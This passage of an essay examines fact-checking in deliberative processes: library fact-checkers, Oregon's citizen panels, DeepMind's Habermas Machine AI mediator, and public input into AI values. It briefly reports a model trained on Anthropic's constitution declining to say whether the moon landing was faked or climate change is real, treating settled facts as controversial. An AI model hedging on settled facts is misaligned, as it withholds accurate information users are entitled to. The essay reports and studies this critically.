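According to Sukrit V, users accepted and trusted the librarians, whose presence made the whole site more credible. But people posted fewer comments on a point after a librarian checked it. The drop remained when Kriplean and colleagues used simulations to account for changes in commenting over time. The check may have settled the question or discouraged people from continuing. The page layout probably contributed, because the librarian's answer took up much of the discussion area. The librarian, the person who had posted the claim and the person who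 had questioned it also could not talk to one another directly. There was little evidence that the checks changed anyone's opinion of a measure in the short term.

### Should librarians judge political claims?

The main criticism came from the librarians themselves. The Urban Libraries Council reports that some were uneasy about judging the accuracy of statements, answering legal questions and appearing biased. Librarians usually help people find sources and let them draw their own conclusions. If a library marks one campaign's claims as questionable more often than another's, it may lose the trust that made it a good choice for the job, even if each verdict is correct.

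Kinney replied that the librarians were "not the final word on what is the truth" and expected users to add to their findings. The citations let a doubtful reader repeat the research. This is a good defence of the research but a weaker one of the labels, since someone who reads only the word "questionable" will take it as a ruling. The library concluded that similar projects should continue, with better training and more time. It repeated the service in 2014 with the same three verdicts, according to Madison Park Times' *Librarians to fact-check election info* (2014).

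Fact-checking also takes a lot of librarians' time. Each check took up to two hours, so the 55 checks took up to 110 hours of research, not counting the second librarian's review. A larger site would need many more librarians or a way to choose between requests. Software that sorts claims automatically (discussed in a later section) might help.

### How Oregon's panels write their page

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review deals with the predictions and legal claims that the librarians turned down. The state tried it in 2010 and made it permanent in 2011. A commission of former panellists and political appointees chooses a ballot measure, and the organisers select about two dozen citizens who together resemble the state's population. In moderated sessions over several days, the panellists question independent experts and advocates for both sides. They then write a single page for the voters'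 pamphlet, the official election guide. The page contains "key findings" about the measure, followed by arguments for and against.

A claim becomes a finding when the panel votes to include it. Before the vote, panellists can ask where the claim came from and hear the other side's answer. They have to decide both whether the claim is well supported and whether it is important enough to include, so a true but trivial claim should fail. The panellists' views about what matters therefore affect which facts become findings.

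In 2012, for example, Oregonians voted on Measure 85, a proposal to direct certain corporate tax refunds to schools. A panel can confirm where the money would go by reading the measure. It is harder to establish whether schools would end up with more money, because legislators might respond by cutting other school funding. A librarian would have to reject the claim that schools would gain as hypothetical, while a panel can question people who know how the state writes its budget. The answer is still a forecast, and printing it as a finding may make it look more certain than it is.

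Arguments may also contain factual claims, such as that a measure will create jobs. Voters may treat these claims as mere opinion because the page lists them separately, below the findings, even if the evidence for them is good.

### What a vote can tell voters about a fact

Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result, explains why a group's vote can be more reliable than one member's judgment. Suppose 25 panellists judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of voting for a true claim and a 40% chance of voting for a false one. The table shows the effect of two possible rules for accepting a finding.

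| Votes needed out of 25 | Chance that a true claim passes | Chance that a false claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 85% | 15% |
| 17 | 27% | 0.4% |

A simple majority does much better than a single panellist. The stricter rule excludes nearly all false claims, but also most true ones. Choosing between the rules means deciding whether it is worse to mislead voters or to leave them uninformed. Rudner described the same choice for scientists deciding whether to accept a hypothesis.

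Real panellists, however, hear the same witnesses and discuss the claims together, so their judgments aren't independent. A persuasive but mistaken expert could mislead most of them at once, which makes a large vote for a finding weaker evidence than the calculation implies. Discussion can also make the panel more accurate than the calculation implies, if one panellist notices an error and explains it to the others.

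Early versions of the page also reported how many panellists supported the measure itself. Organisers have since moved away from this because the panels are small. With 24 people, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so a 14 to 10 vote is weak evidence of what other citizens would conclude. The votes on findings aren't meant to estimate public opinion, so this objection doesn't apply to them directly. But a second panel might have chosen different findings, and running two panels on one measure would show how much the selection depends on who serves on the panel.

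### Are the findings accurate?

Researchers evaluated the panels from the start. Gastil and Knobloch wrote the *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* on the 2010 reviews with funding from the National Science Foundation. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues wrote the *Evaluation Report on the 2012 Citizens' Initiative Reviews* for the commission that runs the reviews, with funding from the Kettering Foundation and Pennsylvania State University. In an article on the website of Democracy Fund, an American foundation, the evaluators concluded that ordinary citizens can give other voters "accurate and useful information", but that the review does not cure all the weaknesses of direct votes on legislation.

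This is favourable evidence from people who did not run the panels. But Gastil took part in both evaluations and in the main experiments on voters, so a check by researchers unconnected to that work would be valuable. For instance, experts could judge the findings mixed with claims from campaign leaflets, without knowing that a citizens' panel had written any of them.

### Does the page correct what voters believe?

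To test whether a panel's page informs voters, researchers randomly assign some people to read it and then ask everyone factual questions about the measure. Gastil and colleagues (2023) pooled such experiments from 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018. The data cover 10,872 registered voters, 82 factual claims and 67,120 scored answers. Reading the page improved voters' knowledge, and the effect was larger among those with more faith in deliberation. People who doubt that a group of citizens can work out the facts therefore seem to learn the least from it.

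A harder test is whether people accept facts that are inconvenient for their own side. Már and Gastil (2020), in *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning*, studied a measure to regulate genetically modified seeds. Under motivated reasoning, a committed environmentalist would readily believe that such seeds do harm but resist evidence that they don't, and someone who dislikes environmental regulation would do the reverse.

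Reading the findings made voters' factual beliefs more accurate, whatever their party or earlier attitudes to the environment. In some cases, the people who learned most were those who, according to the theory, should have resisted most. The pooled study also found little sign of reasoning towards a favoured conclusion, and some evidence that the page made readers try harder to be accurate. These voters had only read a page, whereas the America in One Room organisers had attributed the motive to be accurate to face-to-face discussion.

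Voters with more accurate beliefs may still disagree about the measure. An environmentalist can accept that a seed is safe to eat and still want to restrict it because it gives a few companies too much power over farmers. If the page corrects beliefs about the seed's safety and leaves the judgment about corporate power to the reader, it has separated facts from values as its designers intended. However, evaluators found that the page also helped voters work out what a measure implied for their values and made their thinking about those values more coherent.

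Two features of the experiments limit these results. Knowledge scores depend on the researchers' answer key, so if a panel's finding were false but the researchers scored it as true, readers who believed it would appear to have learned something. The experiments also showed people the page directly, whereas voters at home have to open the pamphlet and find it.

### Can a vote settle a fact?

One criticism of Oregon's design is that two dozen amateurs, after a few days of testimony, may vote to endorse a claim that specialists know to be wrong, and the state then prints it in an official guide. Campaigns also have an incentive to present their claims as neutral facts, since a finding helps them more than another argument listed for their side.

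Warren and Gastil's *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* starts from the premise that even attentive citizens can't master most public decisions, so they have to trust someone. Democracies often give them little help in choosing whom to trust. Parties, campaigns and other sources of advice usually want a particular result. Randomly chosen citizens in a minipublic have no campaign to win, and they have spent days on a question that other voters may give ten minutes. Juries similarly decide facts in court, although a judge keeps unreliable evidence from them.

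Oregon voters seem to accept this reasoning. Partisans often see balanced news coverage as hostile to their side, but a survey about two of the 2014 pages found no such effect. Voters judged the pages more favourably when they felt they knew how the panel worked and who took part. Their trust suggests that people will read the page, but it doesn't show that the findings are correct.

A librarian's answer comes with sources, which a reader who distrusts the librarian can check. A panel's finding depends more on trust in the panel, but panellists can ask an expert follow-up questions, which a librarian can't do with a published study. Panels are also better suited to choosing which facts matter, because that choice involves values and librarians have no special claim to make it for voters. Two hours of a librarian's time are probably more useful than a panel's vote for finding out where a figure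 such as 37% came from.

The guide could include a response to a claim within two days, while Oregon's page has to be finished before printing, so it can't cover anything a campaign says afterwards. An organiser could combine the two designs by having librarians trace the sources of claims for a panel and then keep answering voters' questions until election day.

Neither project has had secure funding. The Living Voters Guide closed after six years, though Gastil (2022), in *Can Voters Trust Each Other*, calls it an inspiration for later work on helping voters deliberate. Oregon made its review permanent by law but has set aside no permanent funding for it, so panels have met only in years when the organisers could raise enough money.

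## The Habermas Machine: an AI mediator that does not check facts

Like Oregon's panels, the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator, uses votes to decide what a group's statement will contain. Oregon's panellists question witnesses before they vote on a claim, but the Habermas Machine's groups hear no witnesses, and a language model predicts most of the votes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the system and test it with 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in Science in October 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, they write, proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

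### From five opinions to one statement

The machine acts as a "caucus mediator", who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The members of a group, usually five people, never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

A generative model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. It is a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, with further training on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly. A smaller model, the reward model, then estimates how much each member would like each candidate, based on what that member wrote. It learned to do this from earlier participants' rankings. Its scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers statement A to statement B depends only on the difference between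 the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 means a 73% chance.

The scores give a predicted ranking for each member, and the system combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins. If none does, the rule compares chains of victories (A beats B, which beats C), treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win. The rule also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all of them.

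The machine repeats this process to produce several statements, typically four. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule determines the winner. Each member then writes a private critique of the winning statement, the machine drafts revised statements, and the members rank those too. They then choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes.

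No step in the Habermas Machine's process checks whether a claim is true. Participants rate the quality of each statement's argument, and the reward model was trained partly on such ratings, but people who share a mistaken belief will probably give high ratings to arguments that rely on it.

### How a shared mistake can survive

Suppose a town council wants to save money by turning off the streetlights after midnight. Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev have heard that burglaries doubled when a neighbouring town did this, and say so in their opinions. Ella has read the police figures, which show no change. To keep the example small, the generative model writes only three candidates, and the reward model gives them these scores.

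| Candidate statement | Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev (each) | Ella | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Keep the lights on, because burglaries doubled next door. Save money with cheaper bulbs. | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.20 |
| B: Keep the lights on. Save money with cheaper bulbs. | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| C: Burglaries did not rise next door, so try turning off some of the lights. | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.40 |

Statement A beats each of the others by four votes to one, so it wins even though it contains the false claim. The four people who rank A above B hardly care whether the statement mentions burglaries. Their scores for A and B differ by 0.2, which means a 55% chance that each would prefer A. Ella's scores differ by 3, which means a 95% chance that she would prefer B. But a ranking records only the order, so her strong preference counts no more than each of their slight ones.

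If the system had averaged the scores instead, statement B would have won and the false claim would have disappeared. A 2022 predecessor of the machine combined predicted agreement in similar ways. In their 2026 essay on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues explain that adding up scores assumes one person's strength of feeling is comparable to another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. That is a good reason to use rankings, though in this case they preserve a mistake that nobody feels strongly about. Averaging would also have kept the false claim if the four had cared more about the burglaries.

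Ella can cite the police figures in her critique, but the others won't read it. They will see the figures only if the generative model includes them in a candidate statement and that statement wins a simulated election. The reward model predicts the votes from what people have written, and four of the five wrote without knowing the figures. A likely compromise is a statement that burglaries doubled, "although one of us disagrees", which presents Ella's fact as a minority opinion. In a face-to-face discussion, Dev could have asked her where she got the figures.

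Better language models would not remove the problem. Chinchilla dates from 2022, and a current model might well include the right figure in a candidate statement. But the reward model would still predict that some participants would reject that statement, which would make it less likely to be selected.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 439 people in 75 groups and randomly choosing one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human mediators, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted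 for length.

A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but a statement can be informative without being accurate. The claim that burglaries doubled makes statement A more informative than statement B, at least to a reader who doesn't know the claim is false.

In the main experiments, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, the researchers measured division before and after the discussions. They scored each group by the difference between the shares on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scored 60 points and a unanimous group 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without receiving a group statement, and their agreement did not change. Mediation therefore increased agreement in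 a way that exposure to other views alone did not. The mediator may not have to be an AI, since convergence was similar in an exploratory analysis of cases where the human mediator's statement won.

The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to the minority in each group. They used a model that turns text into a list of numbers and measured where each opinion and statement fell on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the initial statements weighted their opinions in proportion, at 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

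This is good evidence that the machine does not simply favour the majority. But the method measures a statement's position on the question, not its factual claims. A revised statement could move towards Ella's position, for example by suggesting a trial on two quiet streets, and still repeat the claim that burglaries doubled. Tessler and colleagues report no test of what participants knew, so we can't tell from the results whether the groups converged on accurate beliefs or on shared mistakes.

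### Nine questions without a briefing

The machine came closest to a real deliberative event in a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises such assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that resembled the UK population. Small groups used the machine to discuss nine questions over three one-hour sessions. The assembly left out the stage in which participants normally gather facts and hear from experts.

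*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact questions. All nine mix facts and values, and the middle columns give examples of each. Where Tessler and colleagues report a shift, the last column gives the share of participants who agreed with the proposal before and after deliberation.

| Question | A factual issue | A value judgment | Agreement |
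|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison? | Whether prison reduces crime | How much punishment offenders deserve | 60% to 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter? | How many more people would come | What the country owes refugees | 39% to 51% |
| Encourage more national pride? | Whether pride makes people help one another | Whether such pride is good in itself | 42% to 57% |
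| Raise the minimum wage? | Whether employers would cut jobs | How to weigh higher pay against lost jobs | 77% to 85% |
| Set a goal of net zero by 2050? | What it would cost | What people owe future generations | 75% to 80% |
| Provide free childcare from birth? | Whether more parents would work | Who should pay to raise children | Opposition rose from 33% to 41% (not significant) |
| Raise the retirement age from 66 to 68? | How long people stay healthy | What is fair between generations | No clear shift |
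| Apply to rejoin the European Union? | How trade would change | How much national independence matters | No change |
| Has the internet been a net positive for humanity? | How it affects mental health | How to weigh its benefits and harms | No clear shift |

The question about net zero has a misleading premise, because the UK had already put that goal into law in 2019. An advisory board would probably have noticed this. A participant who did not know about the law might have supported or opposed the goal as a new commitment.

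Other questions in the machine's collection of about 5,500 vary in how much they depend on facts. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reproduces a sample that includes whether the UK has "a moral duty to admit more refugees", which is mostly about values, and whether to tax sugary drinks, which depends heavily on whether people would drink less of them. Some questions also suggest a fact through their wording. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), points to one about whether to "further increase taxes for corporations", which may imply that these taxes have already gone up a lot.

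The machine's statements also contain factual claims. Dong and colleagues quote one on prisons, according to which much evidence suggests that prison can harm prisoners, "with no benefit to the wider community". The claim about harm is plausible, but "no benefit" would be false if locking people up prevented even a few crimes. The assembly had no expert to tell the participants what the evidence was.

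The machine itself can introduce a false claim. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting in which the machine suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea no participant had mentioned. Such additions can be useful compromises, but they can also include factual claims that nobody made.

Opinion in the assembly shifted on several questions even though participants received no briefing, which complicates Fishkin and Luskin's view that information drives opinion change in deliberative polls. Participants may have learned facts from one another through the statements, or they may have responded to reasons and a wish to agree. Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine had pushed people. Groups that received more statements on the "agree" side were not significantly more likely to move toward that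 side. This result makes a crude bias less likely, but the check, like the tests for conformity in deliberative polls, could miss a slant that all the groups share.

### Ways to add information

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their Science paper that the machine cannot check facts and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They say other democratic processes share this weakness, since those processes also assume that free and fair discussion can produce legitimate agreement. But they add that such processes often include expert testimony, and that any real use of the machine should be part of a larger process.

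In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues call the omission deliberate and consider how to repair it. Besides the "expert on tap", a model that supplies facts, they suggest an AI assistant that could help each person before the group begins by explaining the topic, testing their assumptions and perhaps countering misinformation. In the streetlights example, this would change the opinions that the reward model uses to predict votes. If Ann and her neighbours had seen the police figures before writing, they might not have mentioned burglaries, or might have explained why they doubted the figures.

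Participants could also check one another. The essay models this on Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users add context to misleading posts. Participants would challenge factual claims in a "side-deliberation", with an AI helping them find sources. A process like the machine's own could then select the notes with broad support. Unlike Ella's critique, a note would come with a source that the others could read. But if the group has to approve the note, Ella still needs the support of people who think she is wrong. The organisers could avoid this by showing every note that has a reliable source, though somebody would then have to decide which sources are reliable.

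Tessler and colleagues warn that trying to improve a deliberation can become "cooking the books" if it unfairly silences minority views or takes decisions out of people's hands. They also note that an assistant that builds rapport with people could manipulate them.

The warning about minorities applies even when a checker relies on good sources. Suppose Ella is the one who believes that burglaries rose. She lives in the neighbouring town and knows several victims who didn't call the police. A checker that had only the police figures would mark her claim as false, although she has a reason to think the figures are incomplete. It would be better to show the group both the figures and her reason for doubting them, much as the Korean organisers tried to do with footnotes.

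### Is this deliberation?

Critics have mostly objected to the idea of deliberation behind the machine's design. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. He writes that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values, and that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other. A group might therefore have only an "illusion of consensus".

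Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think the AI that wrote it is neutral. This worry applies especially to factual claims. A reader may discount a neighbour's story about burglaries but take it more seriously when it appears in a calm paragraph that seems to come from an impartial source.

Palomo Hernández argues that the machine rests on a misreading of Habermas, who held that participants must be open to agreement but need not reach it. Habermas also held that any outcome must remain open to challenge, and in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable". The machine always produces a statement, and the process ends there. Palomo Hernández also objects that group members never have to give reasons to one another, and that the designers and a language model chose the questions.

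Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Palomo Hernández concedes that the machine does not choose the questions, so a town could supply its own. His complaint that the system maximises the group's total satisfaction fits the 2022 predecessor better than the current version, which counts rankings. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record what a group disagrees about, and that participants remain free to criticise or reject it. According to their essay, participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and private mediation spares people the fear of being judged.

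The objection about giving reasons is harder to answer for factual claims. People who have to defend a claim in front of others may discover that they can't, and the others can ask for a source. The machine relays claims without that test.

The essay defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. This is a sensible way to keep a discussion going, and it explains how people with different views can endorse the same text. It is riskier when the text guides a decision. If four people accept for the sake of argument that burglaries doubled, a council that reads their statement may think the four know this to be true.

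*Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) makes a wider critique. It calls the machine "deliberation without citizens" and argues that tools like it give large technology companies a role in democracy while bypassing parties, trade unions and social movements. Such organisations have their own interests, but they also have the staff and the motive to find errors. In South Korea, a nuclear society noticed the misleading figures on Japanese electricity prices, but five people with five minutes each are unlikely to catch an error like that.

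Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the designers built the machine to bring people together and then treated convergence as a sign that it had worked. The criticism is fair, though the designers also measured the quality of the statements and the treatment of minorities.

The machine might also get agreement by being vague. Dong and colleagues tested this on its statements for eight of the nine assembly questions. They used language models to simulate people with different views, and counted a statement as ambiguous if the simulated people disagreed about which actions it allowed. Among real participants, the more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, but the share who disagreed hardly changed, so vagueness did not seem to win over opponents. The measure is rough, since its scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with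 human ratings on a separate set of university speech policies. If the result holds, optimizing for strong agreement may favor specific statements, which may be false.

### Later systems

Some later tools do assess evidence. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, in which a language model scores a statement from 0 to 100 on several qualities, including whether its claims match "the strength and nature of cited evidence". The rubric keeps quality separate from popularity, so a statement like "the wage should be fair" may have wide support but a low score. In the streetlights example, a separate score could show the group that statement A cites no evidence for its claim about burglaries, even though four of the five like it.

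The score has the same limit as the experts' check in the Korean poll, since a claim can match its source and still mislead. The language model also has to judge how strong the evidence is.

*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different problem, the time that participants spend reading and writing, by letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. A representative could in principle read far more evidence than the person it stands for, but agreement among AI systems does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), researchers had groups of language models repeat discussions that people had held about a problem with a correct answer. The models agreed more than the people had, and when they nearly all agreed, it was mostly on a wrong answer.

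## Public input into AI values: Collective Constitutional AI and the moral graph

The groups that tested the Habermas Machine discussed public policy, but developers have also asked the public how AI systems should behave. Two projects that asked Americans this question handled factual claims differently. For Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023, Anthropic (the company that makes the chatbot Claude) and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited people to vote on one another's short statements. The most widely accepted statements became rules for a model, including some about how it should treat facts. For the moral graph, the Meaning Alignment Institute used an OpenAI grant to build a chatbot that interviewed people about the values behind their opinions and filtered out slogans, policy positions and most factual claims. Unlike company-sponsored deliberative polls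 about AI, neither project gave participants a vetted briefing.

### How Polis groups voters

Constitutional AI trains a language model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices serve as training data. Anthropic's staff had put together Claude's constitution from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes training an experimental model on principles from the public instead.

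For Collective Constitutional AI, researchers recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. They required participants to have recently read about generative AI and talked about it with family or friends, because pilots without this requirement had attracted a lot of spam. The participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's.

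*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explains how Polis groups voters. The site stores votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal components analysis finds the two voting patterns that best separate people and uses them to place everyone on a flat map. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups of people who voted alike. Nobody has to state a party or an ideology. In this case Polis found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

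Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", a measure from Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*. With two groups, the formula is:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 79% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.475. The lowest-scoring statement that Huang and colleagues accepted had a score of about 0.72, so at least 72% of each group had to agree.

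This stops the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. A statement that 10% of each group rejects scores 0.81 and becomes a principle, whatever the objectors' reasons. Those objectors might be the few participants who know that the statement rests on a mistake.

### Which statements became principles

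The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant suggestions and statements too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They counted a suggestion as irrelevant if a constitution could not bring it about, such as that the AI should report illegal activity or keep up with current events. Both are opinions about what a chatbot ought to do, but the moderators excluded them because of a factual judgment about what this kind of training can achieve. The judgment was reasonable, but it applied to one training method at one time. Many chatbots can now look up the news on the web, so the suggestion about current events would be practical today.

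Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They then merged similar statements, which left 75 principles, and about half the concepts overlapped with Anthropic's. Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points.

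The consensus rule filtered out the sharpest disagreements about values. Participants voted on one statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups, so the constitution has no principle on which should come first.

### What the public meant by "objective"

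The public constitution put much more weight on objectivity and impartiality than Anthropic's did. The table lists some of the relevant principles, with a guess at what each would favour if a user asked whether climate change is real.

| The model should choose the answer that… | Likely effect on the climate question |
|---|---|
| gives balanced information reflecting all sides | Gives sceptics some space |
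| is most grounded in facts | Says yes |
| keeps to facts rather than opinion | Says yes, if the model classes the claim as a fact |
| avoids information that lacks high confidence | Depends on how much confidence counts as high |
| acknowledges more than one correct answer | Avoids a verdict |
| least endorses misinformation | Depends on who decides what is misinformation |

People with opposite views on climate change could vote for all of these. A sceptic may expect an objective chatbot to present both sides, while a climate scientist expects it to report the evidence. The vote recorded agreement on the word "objective", but participants did not have to choose between the two readings. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also suggest that participants could have seen examples of a model's behaviour, which would have shown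 them what they were voting for.

In a deliberative poll, the advisory board decides whether a sceptical view deserves space in the briefing. Here a language model made that decision each time it compared two answers, using whatever it had learned about climate change and balance.

The wording also changed when researchers merged similar statements. One participant had asked for information that reflects "both sides of the political spectrum". The researchers combined this with two broader statements into the principle about all sides of a situation. Balance between parties is sensible for questions about an election, but a rule covering every situation also applies to settled facts such as the moon landing. Another participant wanted the AI to state only "proven facts", but the merged version asked it to keep to facts over opinion, which leaves out the standard of proof. Three researchers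 merged the statements independently and settled their differences by discussion, but even these careful choices affected where the model would draw the line between facts and values. The public endorsed the principle about high confidence, but it was originally one of the researchers' own statements.

### How the two models answered

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution (the public model) and another on Anthropic's (the standard model), keeping everything else the same. The models scored about equally on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of an established test. Human raters slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

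When a researcher asked whether the moon landing was faked, the standard model answered that it had no view on controversial claims. The public model answered no and explained the evidence. Asked whether climate change is real, the standard model again declined to judge. The public model began with the same refusal, but then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus that climate change is real and caused by humans. It then left the truth to be determined by "human scientists and citizens".

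Scientists have settled both questions, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why the public model hedged on climate change. It may have treated the question as partly political. On questions from opinion surveys, it declined to answer more often than the standard model, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group than the standard model's were. Huang and colleagues think the emphasis on objectivity made the model more likely to state scientific findings and less likely to take political positions. If so, the model had to sort questions into scientific and political ones, and climate change fits both categories.

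The conversations are only illustrations. Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the models, and they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that how closely such models follow a specific principle still needed investigation.

### Interviews instead of votes

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) criticises Collective Constitutional AI for collecting a mixture of policies, goals and vague hopes. Its best example is the principle that the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities", which would be hard to apply. But part of the criticism is unfair. The paper's list of supposedly shared values includes the statement that the AI should not give advice, which Huang and colleagues had rejected because few people agreed with it.

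Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans who resembled the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

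The study relies on the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately counts as a value because it reflects what you cherish. Needing the restaurant to be open does not count, since it is only a practical requirement.

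A chatbot running on GPT-4 conducted the interviews. It first asked what ChatGPT should consider when answering the question. Many people reply with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot then asked what good the rule was meant to protect, when they had faced a similar choice, or whom they admired for handling one well. It kept returning to what they had paid attention to when choosing.

The chatbot turned the answers into a "values card", which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things for ChatGPT to pay attention to. For example, the card "Igniting Curiosity" lists signs of genuine curiosity and chances to guide people towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied with the card. About 97% ended up with a card, and the process typically took 15 minutes.

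### Voting on which value is wiser

The participants then compared other people's values. GPT-4 wrote short stories about a character who moves from one value to another in a particular context. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the character had become wiser, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as finding a value that clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. If most voters said yes, the pair of values became a link in the moral graph. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links.

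Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. A value ranks high if people judge it wiser than other high-ranking values. They hoped this would bring out expertise. In the abortion case, they treated women who had considered an abortion as experts. The most common value among these women, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is a single value from about 13 interviews, and the women's expertise is in what the decision is like, not in the medical facts.

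The stories reintroduced factual claims that the interviews had left out. In one, a parent gives up "Inspiring Discipline" for "Igniting Curiosity" after concluding that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more strongly than discipline alone. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that both values aim at a sense of achievement, and that curiosity reaches it more effectively. Whether it does is an empirical question that psychologists could test. Someone who votes that the parent became wiser may simply accept this claim, though its only support was a story GPT-4 had written to make the change seem plausible.

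Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that model bias could affect the stories and that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by writing an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction for each pair of values. If voters endorsed both stories, their votes would reflect the writing more than the values.

### The claim that opponents share values

About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought their value had a fair position in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, and the moral graph scored higher on every relevant survey question. However, people may enjoy being listened to for 15 minutes, so these ratings reflect the interview more than the resulting values.

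The Meaning Alignment Institute's report, *OpenAI x DFT*, concludes that disagreement over values is at least partly an illusion caused by "ideological commitments", its term for rules and slogans. Republicans and Democrats gave somewhat different values, but often agreed that a third value was wiser than either. Voters seriously disagreed about the direction of only 2 of 71 potential links.

This agreement is about how a chatbot should respond to someone, and participants still disagreed about abortion itself, as the institute recognises. Some of the agreement also follows from the definitions. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it is meant to justify one political arrangement over another. The belief that the state should forbid abortion is a value judgment in the ordinary sense, but on this definition it is ideological, and the interview is designed to draw out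 something more personal behind it. If a method excludes the values people fight about, the rest will look more compatible.

### One participant's objection

A published transcript shows how the filter worked on the response to the abortion question that Klingefjord and colleagues rated most ideological. The participant wrote that life is sacred to God, that "the baby feels pain and has a soul", and that having an abortion would be murder. The participant meant the claims about pain and the soul as facts. Scientists can investigate whether and when a fetus feels pain, but no experiment could establish whether it has a soul. Calling abortion murder is a moral judgment that depends partly on those two claims.

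The chatbot asked about her own experience, not about any of these claims. She recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", directed ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

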